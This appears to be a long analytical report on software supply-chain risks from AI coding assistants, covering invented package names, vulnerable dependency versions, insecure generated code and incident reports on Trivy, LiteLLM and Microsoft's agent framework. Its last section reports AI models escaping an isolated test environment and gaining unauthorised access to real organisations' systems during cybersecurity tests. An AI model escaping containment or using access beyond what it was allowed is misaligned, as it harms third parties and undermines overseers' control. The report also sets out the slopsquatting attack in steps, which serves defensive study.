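Counts of packages and known flaws show what ends up in a system but not how it got there. In an experiment, researchers can give many developers or models the same task and see where each goes wrong. Coding assistants are especially easy to study this way because a researcher can ask a model thousands of questions and repeat any of them.

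### Invented package names

Suppose the developer at the email-agent company asks an assistant for code that reads PDF attachments. A language model writes by predicting which text is likely to come next, and without a search tool it can't look anything up. For a common task it will usually name a real package that appeared often in its training data, but for a rarer one it may combine familiar words into a plausible package name that nobody has published. If she tries to install it, the registry reports an error and she loses a few minutes.

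An invented package name becomes dangerous once an attacker registers it. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) describes this attack, called slopsquatting. The attacker asks models coding questions, notes which packages in the answers don't exist, and publishes a malicious package under one of those names. Publishing is free and requires only an email address. Later, another developer asks a similar question and gets the same invented name. When the developer installs the package, it runs the attacker's code.

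Several things can still prevent harm. The registry may refuse the name. Socket reviewed 18 invented npm names for Churilov and judged that outsiders couldn't exploit six of them, four because they were in a range of names that belongs to one organisation. The developer may notice that the package is only a day old, the registry may remove it first, or her machine may hold nothing worth stealing. The attack also depends on the model inventing the same name again.

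In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues measured how often models invent package names and how often they repeat them. They gave 16 models about 19,000 prompts, half from the question site Stack Overflow and half written by a language model from descriptions of software projects. To collect package names, they searched the answers for installation commands, asked each model which packages its code needed, and asked which packages might help with the original question. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from the registry's list. Across 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript, at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open-source models were invented. The models invented 205,474 different names in total.

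According to Socket, the researchers tested repetition by taking 500 prompts that had produced an invented package name and running each one ten more times. Their own summary, *Package Hallucinations* (2025), reports that about 45% of the names came back every time and about 60% at least once. Because all the prompts had already failed once, the figures measure how reliably a known mistake recurs, not how often models make one. An attacker would also select prompts that had already failed, though.

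The models in that study date from 2023 and 2024. In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named, compared with 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the older models. The best models had therefore not improved on this test in about two years, although the one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, now did about as well as the commercial models. The five models had 104 invented names in common, so an attacker who registered one of these could reach customers of four different companies.

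Churilov originally reported 127 shared names and higher rates, but 26 of those names came only from correct code. The error arose because many Python packages have one name in the registry and another in code. For example, a developer installs "beautifulsoup4" but writes "import bs4". After Churilov fixed this and other errors and checked every name against the live registries, each model's rate fell by about a fifth.

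Other studies report much higher rates, partly because they tested weaker models and counted differently. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them tiny. The model that named the most packages had only about 1.5 billion parameters, and it invented nearly half of the packages it named. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) examined 82,843 real conversations from 2023 and 2024 in which ChatGPT wrote code. *Skills That Don't Exist* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) asked models and agents to recommend agent skills instead of packages.

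| Study | Models | What it counted | Share invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spracklen and colleagues | 16, from 2023–24 | Every mention of a package | 5.2% (commercial), 21.7% (open-source) |
| Churilov | 5, from 2025–26 | Every mention of a package | 3.6% to 5.0% |
| *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses* | 8, some very small | Every mention of a Python package | 24.7% |
| Khanmohammadi and colleagues | ChatGPT in 2023–24 | Different Python modules | 14.4% |
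| Yuan and colleagues | 12 models and agents | Different skill names | 6.5% to 62.0% |

The last two studies count each name once, however often it comes up. If a model names one real package 99 times and an invented one once, 1% of its mentions are wrong but 50% of its distinct names are. Real names recur more often than invented ones, so this method gives higher rates than counting every mention. Yuan and colleagues also used forum questions about tools and plug-ins in general, many of which no skill could answer. The correct response was often to return no name, which their instructions allowed, but models are bad at declining.

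Giving agents a search tool didn't stop them from inventing skills. When one invented a skill called "visual-studio-code", a web search confirmed that Visual Studio Code exists, but not that anyone had published a skill with that name. Giving the models retrieved information about real skills cut the average rate of invented skills from 40.8% to 3.2%. But even the best-defended system found the right skill only about one time in six, so it was safe largely because it seldom recommended anything.

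### Evidence of real attacks

In the first test of the idea outside the laboratory, the researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models had invented. He had noticed that they kept recommending "huggingface-cli" when the correct name was "huggingface[cli]". Willison recounts in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that the package was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. Download counts include automated copies and scans, so probably far fewer developers fell for it.

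More recently, a set of instructions for coding agents referred to an invented package, "react-codeshift", and copies of the instructions spread to 237 repositories. A researcher registered the name before an attacker could. The package then received a couple of downloads a day, which the security company Aikido attributes to agents following the instructions. An attacker wouldn't have needed a model to invent the name again, because people had already spread it by copying the instructions.

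Churilov checked 2,282 invented package names about six months after the models produced them. Somebody had registered 25 of them, or about 1%. One had carried malware, two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. On average, about 2.7% of the models' answers contained an invented name. If all the names came up equally often, between 1 in 86,000 and 1 in 3,700 answers would name a package that had been registered with malware, depending on how many of the 22 were malicious. Attackers would prefer names that come up often, which raises the risk, but registries remove malware when they find it, as npm did with the one known case.

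Even the malware is uncertain evidence of slopsquatting. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had hosted malware before Churilov's test, and the publishers may have been targeting developers who mistype package names. More than half of the 104 shared names differ from a real package's name by a single character. None of these cases includes a documented victim who installed malware because a model invented its name.

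This could change because the attack is cheap. In dependency confusion, the technique used against PyTorch, an attacker may first have to learn the names of a company's internal packages. *Slopsquatting meets Dependency Confusion* (Nesbitt, 2025) describes this search as the bottleneck. Models supply candidate names on request, and Churilov's entire test cost about $1,160. An assistant that checks whether a package exists before recommending it would catch unregistered names, but it would also approve any name that an attacker had already registered.

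### The versions that agents choose

Coding assistants can choose versions of real packages that have known security flaws. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 Python questions from Stack Overflow and asked for code with version numbers. Among the tasks where a model specified versions, 37% to 56% included at least one version with a publicly known flaw. In most cases, the flaw was public before the model's training data ended. The models tended to choose versions that were popular in that data, which were released 9 to 31 months before it ended.

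Asking the models to pick safe versions made no meaningful difference, but giving them version constraints from an outside source helped substantially. This suggests that the main problem was a lack of current information. The percentages probably overstate the danger, since a program may never use the flawed part of a package. Many of the combinations also failed to install, so a developer would have had to change them anyway.

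Agents working on real projects seem to do better. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, studied pull requests (proposed code changes) from 2,807 popular GitHub projects. When agents added or updated a dependency, they chose a version with a known flaw in 2.46% of cases, compared with 1.64% for humans. A fixed version was available in most of these cases.

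Whether agents or humans look worse depends on the denominator. The agents introduced 924 vulnerable dependencies in 33,596 pull requests, or 2.8 per hundred, while the humans introduced 659 in 6,618, or 10 per hundred. But humans changed far more dependencies per pull request, and they also removed many more existing flaws (1,975, against 826 for agents). Singla and colleagues don't know whether the two groups were doing similar work. A developer updating old packages will fix more flaws than an agent adding a button. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) found that only 1.3% of 26,760 agent pull requests in a similar collection added a new dependency.

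The most recent experiment shows how much an agent's choice of package release depends on the tools it uses. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave two agents 60 tasks that could call for an outside package but didn't mention one. They ran each task three times and checked whether the agent chose the latest release. Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated release in 42 of 146 valid runs (29%) and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 54 of 139 (39%).

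Most of Opus's outdated choices involved GitHub Actions, the add-ons for GitHub's build pipelines. There is no standard command for adding one, so both agents wrote version labels from memory and got an outdated version every time. Without those runs, their rates of outdated choices fall to about 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek. Neither agent chose an outdated version in any of the Python or npm runs, mainly because they used installation commands that fetch the latest release. The same model can thus be always right or always wrong depending on whether the tool supplies the version, which supports the view that errors often result from how a system is designed.

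An outdated version isn't necessarily unsafe, and some of the choices were deliberate. In one task the project had to run on an old version of Java, so both agents picked an older, compatible release.

Sharma and colleagues built a tool, YUL, that blocks an outdated or nonexistent dependency before the agent can save it and gives the agent the version to use. With YUL, Opus ended on the latest release in 39 of 42 runs that began with an outdated choice, and DeepSeek did so in 52 of 54. DeepSeek sometimes mistook the correction for an attack. The newer version was not in its training data, and in one run it reasoned that "v7 doesn't exist" and that the message might be a prompt injection. Opus raised no such suspicion, but its software identified the message as coming from a trusted check, while DeepSeek received it as an unexplained tool error.

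Always taking the newest release carries a different risk. While the poisoned Tensorlake kit was the latest version on npm, a tool like YUL would have rejected the safe older release and directed the agent to the malicious one. Some teams wait a few days before adopting any update, which gives companies like Socket time to spot malware. Sharma and colleagues object that this leaves known flaws in place for longer. Still, a few days' delay seems minor when the versions that models learned in training are often many months old. For GitHub Actions, YUL recommends a specific commit, identified by its hash, instead of a version label. That would have protected users from the attack on Trivy, in which attackers moved existing labels to malicious code.

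### Insecure code in experiments and real conversations

Assistants can also write insecure code. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 students and professionals security-related tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. Participants with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The assistant used codex-davinci-002, an OpenAI model now several generations old.

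*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) describes two other early experiments that came out differently. In one, 58 students wrote a shopping list in C, and those with an assistant produced security bugs at most 10% more often. In the other, 25 students and professionals wrote more secure code with GitHub Copilot on the harder problems, but it made no difference on the easier ones. The disagreement is unsurprising given the small samples and the different tasks and models.

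In a larger experiment, Jost and colleagues hired freelance developers to build part of a website where users register, log in and manage a list of links. Some worked without AI, some used the free version of Google's Gemini and others used the paid version. The researchers checked each of the 159 submissions for five common kinds of flaw, such as badly stored passwords. They found no significant difference in security between the groups, but participants with more programming experience wrote more secure code.

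Gemini may still have an effect. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized difference, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. They also excluded 30 of the original 189 participants for not following the rules on AI use, including seven who had used AI despite being assigned to the group without it. They relied on participants to report these violations. If others broke the rules without reporting it, the groups' AI use differed less than it appeared to, which would have hidden some of any effect.

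Comparing each developer with themselves avoids some of these problems. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers completed tasks both with and without GitHub Copilot. Copilot helped them write working code, but nobody produced a fully secure solution either way, so it would be misleading to blame the assistant alone. Participants knew the researchers would assess security, yet only a few explicitly considered it when using Copilot.

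In all these experiments, a person asked for help and decided what to keep. Many agents now write, run and test whole programs themselves, so the results may not apply to them. An agent could remove flaws by testing its work, or it could leave more in because nobody reads the code.

Laboratory tasks also differ from ordinary use. In *WildCode Revisited*, Khanmohammadi and colleagues searched code from real ChatGPT conversations for insecure patterns and found very different rates for different flaws. Of 264 conversations with code that used hash functions, 54 contained a weak or misused cryptographic method. About 15% of the C and C++ programs contained functions that can easily cause memory errors. Only 17 of 3,032 conversations involving random numbers had a weak generator where it mattered for security.

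A study that tested only hash functions would therefore make ChatGPT look far more dangerous than one that tested only random numbers. Pattern matching is also crude, because it can flag harmless uses of an old hash function, such as spotting duplicate files, and it misses subtle errors in a program's logic. The conversations don't show whether anyone used the code, and the models were versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

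Khanmohammadi and colleagues gave five newer models 1,126 of the original prompts, with different security instructions. Telling a model to act as a security researcher didn't reliably help. Adding the scanner's findings to the prompt gave the best scores for most models, but the score measures the average severity of the flaws, not their number. If a program keeps one serious flaw and gains three minor ones, its score improves even though it has become less secure.

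The researchers also say that newer models invent fewer modules. Their figures support this for Python, where the share fell from 14.4% to 11.7%, but not for JavaScript, where it rose from 3.5% to 6.5%. The two tests used different sets of prompts, so neither change is strong evidence.

### Why developers miss these mistakes

The simplest explanation is that users are not thinking about security. *WildCode Revisited* used an automatic classifier to sort users' opening questions by purpose, which put 21 under secure coding and more than 8,000 under writing code. Among 1,214 English conversations in which the scanner had flagged ChatGPT's code, only six follow-up messages concerned security. In the English conversations with invented modules, no user suspected that the module might not exist, and most kept asking about the resulting errors. The classifier can mislabel questions, but only very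 frequent errors would change this conclusion.

Jost and colleagues told every participant to pay attention to security, and participants in the Copilot study also knew that security mattered. Real users seldom mention it, so the experiments may show developers being more careful than usual.

Reminders and knowledge of security have limited effects on how securely developers write code. Jost and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which 20 students had to store users' passwords, and half were explicitly told to do so securely. Understanding the security concepts did not always lead to a secure solution. Developers were also copying unsafe answers long before they had AI assistants. In a laboratory study of 54 Android developers, also cited by Jost and colleagues, those who relied on Stack Overflow wrote less secure code than those who used official documentation or books.

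Misplaced confidence may make an assistant's errors harder to catch. In Perry and colleagues' experiment, participants with security experience were less likely to trust the assistant's answers and copy them. A developer without that experience has little to help them spot an invented package, because a model recommends it in the same confident tone as a real one.

Wang and colleagues point out that a developer who accepts generated code also accepts the version numbers in it, often without realising that there was a choice. The developer may assume that the assistant checked them, when it only reproduced what was common in its training data. A tool that shows developers the choice, or makes a safe one by default, is likely to help more than telling them to be careful.

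Deadlines are another common explanation. Spracklen and colleagues mention "immense pressure for rapid software delivery", but they tested models, not developers, so this is their opinion, not a finding. Jost and colleagues gave participants two days for a task designed to take two hours, which is more generous than many workplaces would be. To measure the effect of a deadline, researchers would have to vary the time allowed for the same task.

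Surveys and interviews can cover situations that are hard to recreate in a laboratory, such as discovering a leaked key the day before a release. Krause and colleagues (2023) surveyed developers and found that 30.3% had encountered leaked secrets. This figure does not measure how often any one developer leaks a key. People can also report only the leaks they noticed, and when researchers found keys on public websites, many of the owners had evidently not noticed the leak.

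People may also be reluctant to admit mistakes or shortcuts. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) interviewed 15 professional developers about AI assistants and security, but did not record where they worked, because the subject can be sensitive at work. Such precautions encourage frankness, but 15 volunteers, some recruited through other participants, can't show how common a habit is among developers in general.

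## Incident reports: stolen release credentials and poisoned packages

A company whose customers have just installed malware has to explain what went wrong, whereas developers may not want to tell a researcher about their mistakes. LiteLLM, the open-source gateway for requests to different providers' models, had to explain itself twice in 2026. Its reports and those of Aqua Security, which maintains the vulnerability scanner Trivy, describe decisions that people made days or months before the attacks. Both companies have an interest in how the incidents are seen, and LiteLLM had to correct one of its reports within two days.

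### From a scanner's workflow to LiteLLM's publishing token

The March compromise of LiteLLM began in late February with a fault in Trivy's build pipeline, which Trend Micro (2026) identifies as a misconfigured pull_request_target workflow. Anybody can propose a change to an open-source project, so GitHub normally tests a stranger's change without giving the test access to the project's secrets. A pull_request_target workflow has that access, which is useful for chores such as labelling proposals but dangerous if the workflow also runs the stranger's code. Somebody on the project had set up the workflow this way, probably without realising what it allowed. An attacker used the fault to steal an access token belonging to aqua-bot, an account for Trivy's automated jobs. The attack would have ended at this step if the project had run outsiders' code only in workflows without secrets.

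After noticing the theft, the Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and rotated its credentials, according to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). But it missed some, and the attackers used those to keep their access. This looks like a mistaken judgement, since the team apparently believed it had replaced them all. Testing the old credentials afterwards could have revealed the error, but only for the credentials that someone remembered to test. Aqua then wrongly thought it had contained the attackers on 19 March. Three days later, they published two more malicious Trivy images and made some of Aqua's internal code repositories public.

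On 19 March the attackers used their remaining access to make aqua-bot publish a malicious version of the Trivy program, numbered 0.69.4, and to redirect 76 of the 77 version labels of Trivy's GitHub add-on to malicious code. A version label points to a commit, and anyone with sufficient rights can move it to a different one. A pipeline that used the label of a 2022 release would therefore have run code written by the attackers in 2026. The attackers copied the original author, date and message onto each forged commit. The real scan still ran after the malware finished, so users saw the output they expected.

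Users of the add-on referred to it by label, as many pipelines do. Naming an exact commit by its hash would have protected them. Aqua gives two possible explanations for why one label escaped. GitHub's immutable releases feature may have protected it, or the attackers may have left it alone because it already pointed to the commit on which they based their forgeries, and moving it might have drawn attention. If the second explanation is right, the label survived by luck, and nobody should rely on the feature. GitHub also showed an "Immutable" badge beside the poisoned labels, and Aqua advises users not to trust it.

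LiteLLM's release pipeline used Trivy to scan for vulnerabilities. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), names three choices that let the attack through: all steps of the pipeline shared one environment, that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing releases, and the pipeline fetched Trivy without specifying a version. The scanner could therefore read the token that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI. LiteLLM ran this pipeline on CircleCI rather than GitHub's build service, so it probably received the malicious program itself and not one of the redirected labels.

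Changing any one of the three decisions would probably have prevented the attack on LiteLLM. An older, pinned version of Trivy would not have contained the malware. A scanner running in its own environment would have had no access to the publishing token. If the token had expired within minutes, the attackers would have had to use it almost immediately, but Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that the attack on LiteLLM came five days after Trivy was poisoned.

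Many careful teams would have made the same choices. Running a vulnerability scanner before each release is good practice, and Trend Micro points out that a scanner needs broad read access, including to settings and memory that may contain secrets. By adding a scanner to guard against one kind of attack, LiteLLM let outside software read its most valuable keys.

On 24 March the attackers used the token to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, straight to PyPI. The official advisory, which Schaumann (2026) forwarded to a security mailing list in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, also traces the token to Trivy. LiteLLM found no malicious code on the main branch of its source, so reading the code on GitHub would not have revealed the malware to a customer. Version 1.82.8 contained a .pth file, which Python reads every time it starts, so the malware could run even if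 no program on the machine used LiteLLM.

Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. Dholakia and Jaff say they were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC. Wiz's *Three's a Crowd* (2026) says the attackers published them at about 8:30 and PyPI quarantined them at 11:25, nearly three hours later. The two accounts roughly agree on the end time but disagree on the start time.

### Who escaped in March, and who may not have

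People who ran LiteLLM from its official container image were not affected, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). A container image is a file that holds a program and everything it needs to run, as they were when the image was built. LiteLLM builds its image from a list that gives an exact version for each dependency. Starting the image therefore doesn't download the latest LiteLLM from PyPI. A developer who ran the usual installation command that morning without a version number, however, would have received a malicious release.

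Pinned versions were probably not the only reason people running the container images were safe. Dholakia and Jaff say that credentials for publishing the images were in the same environment as the PyPI token, so the attackers could presumably have poisoned the images too, but for some reason did not. If they had, anyone who fetched the newest image would have been exposed, though people still running one from the previous week would have been safe.

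The number of victims is much less certain than the news coverage suggests. Help Net Security reports that in August the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. CloudSEK reached a similar figure. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) presents the exposure as fact in its title, but its summary says only that the releases "may have exposed" credentials. CPO Magazine quotes a warning from the firm behind the estimate that its figures, more than 2,500 companies and 434,000 build pipelines, describe "reconstructed exposure" and do not prove that attackers compromised every company or stole every credential.

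Analysts linked the data to organisations through traces such as email addresses, domains and server names. A trace can point to the wrong organisation, for example if a contractor's laptop holds the address of a client's server, and some of the credentials had nothing to identify their owners. The true number of organisations with exposed credentials could therefore be higher or lower than 2,500. Counting the actual break-ins would require the logs of the affected services.

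### Three stolen identities in October

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March, but on 21 October the new pipeline built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0. The pipeline had published a clean version on 30 March, the day LiteLLM also announced the renewal of its security certifications. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists the main changes: LiteLLM released from a private repository, signed its container images, and used Trusted Publishing, which left no long-lived PyPI token to steal. It also restricted publishing to an account tied to a particular laptop in the office.

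The definitive account of the attack is *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, by two LiteLLM employees, Jensen and Wang (2026). On 27 May somebody committed a settings file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to an experimental platform on which AI agents wrote code and proposed changes. Staff soon spotted the mistake, overwrote the commit and noted which keys needed revoking. Nobody revoked the master key, and Jensen and Wang do not explain why.

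An attacker used the key on 10 October, 136 days after the leak. Strangers try keys planted on GitHub within minutes, so somebody may well have copied this one in May. If so, the delay is unexplained. The key may have passed to someone else, or its first holder may not have known what it gave access to. LiteLLM could have prevented the key's use by revoking it on any of those days.

The platform held a much more powerful credential. Its agents needed to propose changes on GitHub, and somebody had given them the personal token of an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, which could change anything in any of the company's repositories. A separate account for the agents, with permission only to propose changes, would have contained the damage. Two-factor authentication did not help, because GitHub treats a token of this type as belonging to someone who has already passed the second check and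 doesn't ask again before sensitive changes.

The attacker used the owner's token to run workflows on internal branches that collected the secrets available to the build pipeline, including the tokens of two more engineers. The attacker then tried to make the release process fetch its code from a malicious repository, but could not get the change approved because few people had the right to approve it. Finally, the attacker used the owner's token to switch off this safeguard and force the change through.

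The rest of the attack required different accounts. The attacker used the owner's account to start the release, a second engineer's to approve it, and a third to delete the workflow records, which left investigators with fewer logs. Approval by a second person protects against one dishonest or careless engineer, but it gives little protection when an attacker can act as both people. Here the attacker obtained all three identities from a single key that somebody had forgotten to revoke.

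Approval normally required the account on the office laptop. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had knowingly relaxed this safeguard so that any two engineers could start and approve a release, because it wanted to deliver bug fixes more often. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway, which seems right. But that would have left another conspicuous entry in the audit log, and they believe the attacker used separate accounts to avoid doing so. Relaxing the rule therefore probably made the attack harder to notice, but the attack would have been possible without the change.

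### A theory that lasted two days

LiteLLM first gave a different explanation. On the day of the attack, its staff found an unfamiliar user account in an internal LiteLLM deployment that anyone could reach from the internet. They suspected the attacker had got in through a recently patched flaw and taken the engineers' tokens from the deployment's logs. They had seen instances of Claude Code including a user's GitHub token in the body of a response. A gateway that logs responses would store the token, and anyone who could read the logs could copy it.

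The log theory was reasonable, because in March LiteLLM had reported a bug of its own that could write API keys into logs in plain text. Jensen and Wang's account replaced the theory on 23 October, and LiteLLM (2026) has left the original post online with a note that parts of it are wrong. A researcher compiling statistics would have classified the case as a software vulnerability on 21 October and as a failure to revoke a leaked key two days later. Articles from those first days, including IT-Administrator's, still give the log theory, so a researcher who counts causes from news reports could easily record the outdated cause.

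Customers could have noticed a problem in the container image's build record, which named the source repository as Berri-AI/litellm instead of BerriAI/litellm. The official source code for version 1.107.0 on GitHub was clean. Checking the signature alone would not have exposed the problem, because the genuine pipeline had built and signed the release. A program that compared the recorded repository name with the expected one would have caught the extra hyphen, which a person could easily overlook. SLSA recommends this kind of comparison.

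Fast detection did little to shorten the exposure. TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026) reports that several security companies spotted the malicious release within six minutes of its appearance on PyPI at 11:39 UTC, before five in the morning in California. LiteLLM's staff learned of it shortly before 13:00, and the release was frozen by 13:23. The last container images stayed up until 14:20 because the staff had to wake the colleagues who had access to that registry. Having someone on call with the right to withdraw a release could have saved more time than a faster scanner.

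About four and a half hours after the theft, Wiz saw the attacker testing stolen AWS credentials and checking whether they gave access to AI models. On 26 October, Martin (2026) wrote in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

### Microsoft's package and a rough count of downloads

A month later, on 17 November, an attacker published two malicious versions of agent-framework, Microsoft's official Python toolkit for building AI agents. As in the LiteLLM attacks, the malware used a .pth file to run whenever Python started. It installed alongside the framework's genuine core, so programs kept working. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026), PyPI quarantined version 1.26.1 after 31 minutes. Two minutes later the attacker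 uploaded 1.26.2, which stayed up for about eight minutes.

The second upload shows the limits of quarantining a release, which removes the malicious file but not the attacker's access to publish another. Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves de GitHub* (2026) reports that researchers suspect a compromised publishing account, but none of the security firms has explained how anyone might have compromised it. It is still unclear whether someone's decision let the attacker in and, if so, which one. At the end of November, Microsoft still could not say when it would reopen the project's code repository, according to ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*.

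The malware also exposed a weakness in short-lived credentials. It copied stored keys and also requested new ones from cloud services. In Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026), Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder argues that a build system able to request new tokens "is itself a credential". If so, replacing the stored keys is not enough. The security firm StepSecurity cautions that nobody has confirmed that any service granted these requests. Even so, companies that use expiring tokens need to control which code can request them.

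Lock files, which record the exact version of each dependency, would have protected users unless somebody updated them during those 39 minutes. A project whose lock file specified version 1.26.0 would have kept installing 1.26.0. IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* therefore goes too far in claiming that lock files would not have protected users because the malicious versions came from the real publisher.

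Nobody has published a count of how many people installed the malicious versions. A rough estimate needs only two numbers:

downloads ≈ download rate × exposure window

TechRadar gives a rate of 6,900 downloads a day, or about 4.8 a minute. At that rate, there would be about 149 downloads in the first 31 minutes and 38 in the next eight, for a total of about 187. TechRadar reports around 150 for the two versions together, which matches the estimate for the first 31 minutes alone.

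The October attack on LiteLLM is one of the few cases where the method can be tested, because Wiz published a download count. Socket puts LiteLLM's normal download rate at about 23 million a week, or roughly 2,280 a minute.

| Malicious release | Minutes on PyPI | Estimated downloads | Published count |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | 104 | 237,000 | 49,000 |
| agent-framework 1.26.1 | 31 | 149 | None |
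| agent-framework 1.26.2 | 8 | 38 | None |

The estimate for LiteLLM is almost five times too high, probably partly because the normal rate covers every version of a package, and many build pipelines keep requesting a specific older version. The time of day may also have mattered, since the release was removed before 6:30 a.m. on the US west coast. If the same ratio applied to Microsoft's package, the total would fall from 187 to about 40. However, one comparison isn't enough to establish a general correction, and users of a newer package may be more likely to install the latest version.

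Download counts are also a poor measure of installations. Automated copies and scans inflate them, but a company may also download a package once and install it from an internal server on hundreds of machines. It can also be unclear how long a poisoned package was available. For the March attack on LiteLLM, an estimate based on Wiz's times would be more than four times as high as one based on LiteLLM's.

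A small number of installations can still do great damage. SANS Internet Storm Center describes a malicious version of Nx Console, an extension for a popular code editor, that was available for roughly 18 minutes. GitHub's head of security named it as the origin of an intrusion in which attackers copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories. The extension had about 2.2 million total installations, but the damage to GitHub depended on what the affected machine or machines could reach, which can't be calculated by multiplying the installation rate by the time the malicious version was available.

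### Base rates, near misses and attacks that failed

We cannot conclude from these cases that unrevoked keys are the most dangerous mistake, or rank the others, because incident reports describe only the organisations that attackers broke into. To learn how much a practice adds to the risk, one would also need to know how many organisations follow it and come to no harm.

Incident reports cannot show how much other projects would reduce their risk by removing long-lived publishing tokens from their build pipelines. In an invented example, 9,000 of 10,000 software projects keep such a token, and attackers compromise ten projects in a year, nine of which keep one. The token would appear in nine of the ten incident reports, yet the compromise rate would be 0.1% in both groups, with nine of 9,000 projects compromised among those with a token and one of 1,000 among those without. A token that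 attackers steal and use is still part of the cause of that particular incident, as it was at LiteLLM in March.

Known cases also tend to be the ones that were easy to notice, because an unnoticed theft produces no incident report. The second malicious LiteLLM version in March was discovered because of a bug. Its .pth file started the malware, which started another copy of Python, which read the .pth file again, and so on until the computer ran out of memory. Callum McMahon, a developer, investigated when his machine froze. Trend Micro's *your ai stack just handed over your root keys* concludes that nobody would have noticed if the attackers had written better code. That is probably an exaggeration, given how quickly security firms caught the October release, but a less noticeable version might well have lasted longer.

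Companies seldom publicize near misses either, since most have no reason to announce that nothing happened. LiteLLM was an exception. In May, attackers poisoned more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages, including the official Python SDK of the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM connects to Mistral's models, so its customers had reason to worry. Its *Security Update* (2026) explained that LiteLLM calls Mistral's service directly and does not use the SDK. Avoiding that dependency protected LiteLLM, whether or not security was the reason for the choice.

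The malicious release never reached Aqua's commercial products, which use a separate copy of Trivy that deliberately lags behind the open-source version and passes a security review before each update. The delay, the review and the separate build systems may each have been enough to stop it, so we can't tell from the incident which of them mattered.

A successful attack can include earlier attempts that failed. LiteLLM's approval rules stopped the attacker's first attempt to change the release process in October. That attempt became public because the attacker then found a way around the rules and LiteLLM had to investigate. If the attacker had given up after the first attempt, the rules would have prevented a serious compromise, and probably nobody outside the company would have heard about the attempt.

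## Incident reports: errors of configuration, release and access

In both LiteLLM cases, an attacker exploited someone's error to break in. Errors can also do harm without an attacker. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported two such cases in 2026: test machines that were connected to the internet by mistake, and a software release that contained private source code. In a third case, attackers tricked two employees and stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

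Companies often attribute such incidents to "human error", usually correctly, since somebody chose the setting or opened the file. But this explains little unless the company also works out why a competent person made the error and why nothing caught it in time.

### An open connection in Anthropic's tests

Before Anthropic releases a model, it measures how well the model can break into computers. Outside companies, including Irregular, build some of the tests. The model has to retrieve hidden information from a machine on a simulated network. Anthropic switches off its usual safeguards for these tests because they would block the behaviour it wants to measure, so safety depends heavily on isolating the test machines from real systems.

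On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of those runs, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations through connections that should have been closed.

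The instructions for each test told the model that it had no internet access, so Anthropic evidently assumed that Irregular's machines were cut off from the internet. Anthropic attributes the error to a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. It says that neither knew about the fault, but does not say what Irregular had assumed. Irregular was still investigating the incident itself when it commented for Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

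Anthropic also calls the fault a misconfiguration, which is slightly different from a misunderstanding. In a misunderstanding, each company might think that closing the connection is the other's job, and a clearer contract would help. It would not help with a misconfiguration, where both companies could agree on whose job it is and that person could still get a setting wrong.

Testing the network could have caught either error. In one incident the test machine had direct internet access, so a single attempt to open an outside website would have revealed the problem. Other connections were less obvious and would have taken a more thorough search to find. Anthropic acknowledges that it would have helped to validate every path carefully before the tests began and to monitor the runs live.

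Anthropic generally had software review a sample of the run records afterwards instead of monitoring every run live. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A random 1% sample would have had only a 6% chance of including any of the six, and even a 10% sample would have missed all of them more than half the time. Rare and serious problems therefore call for a check on every run, though sampling works well for common ones.

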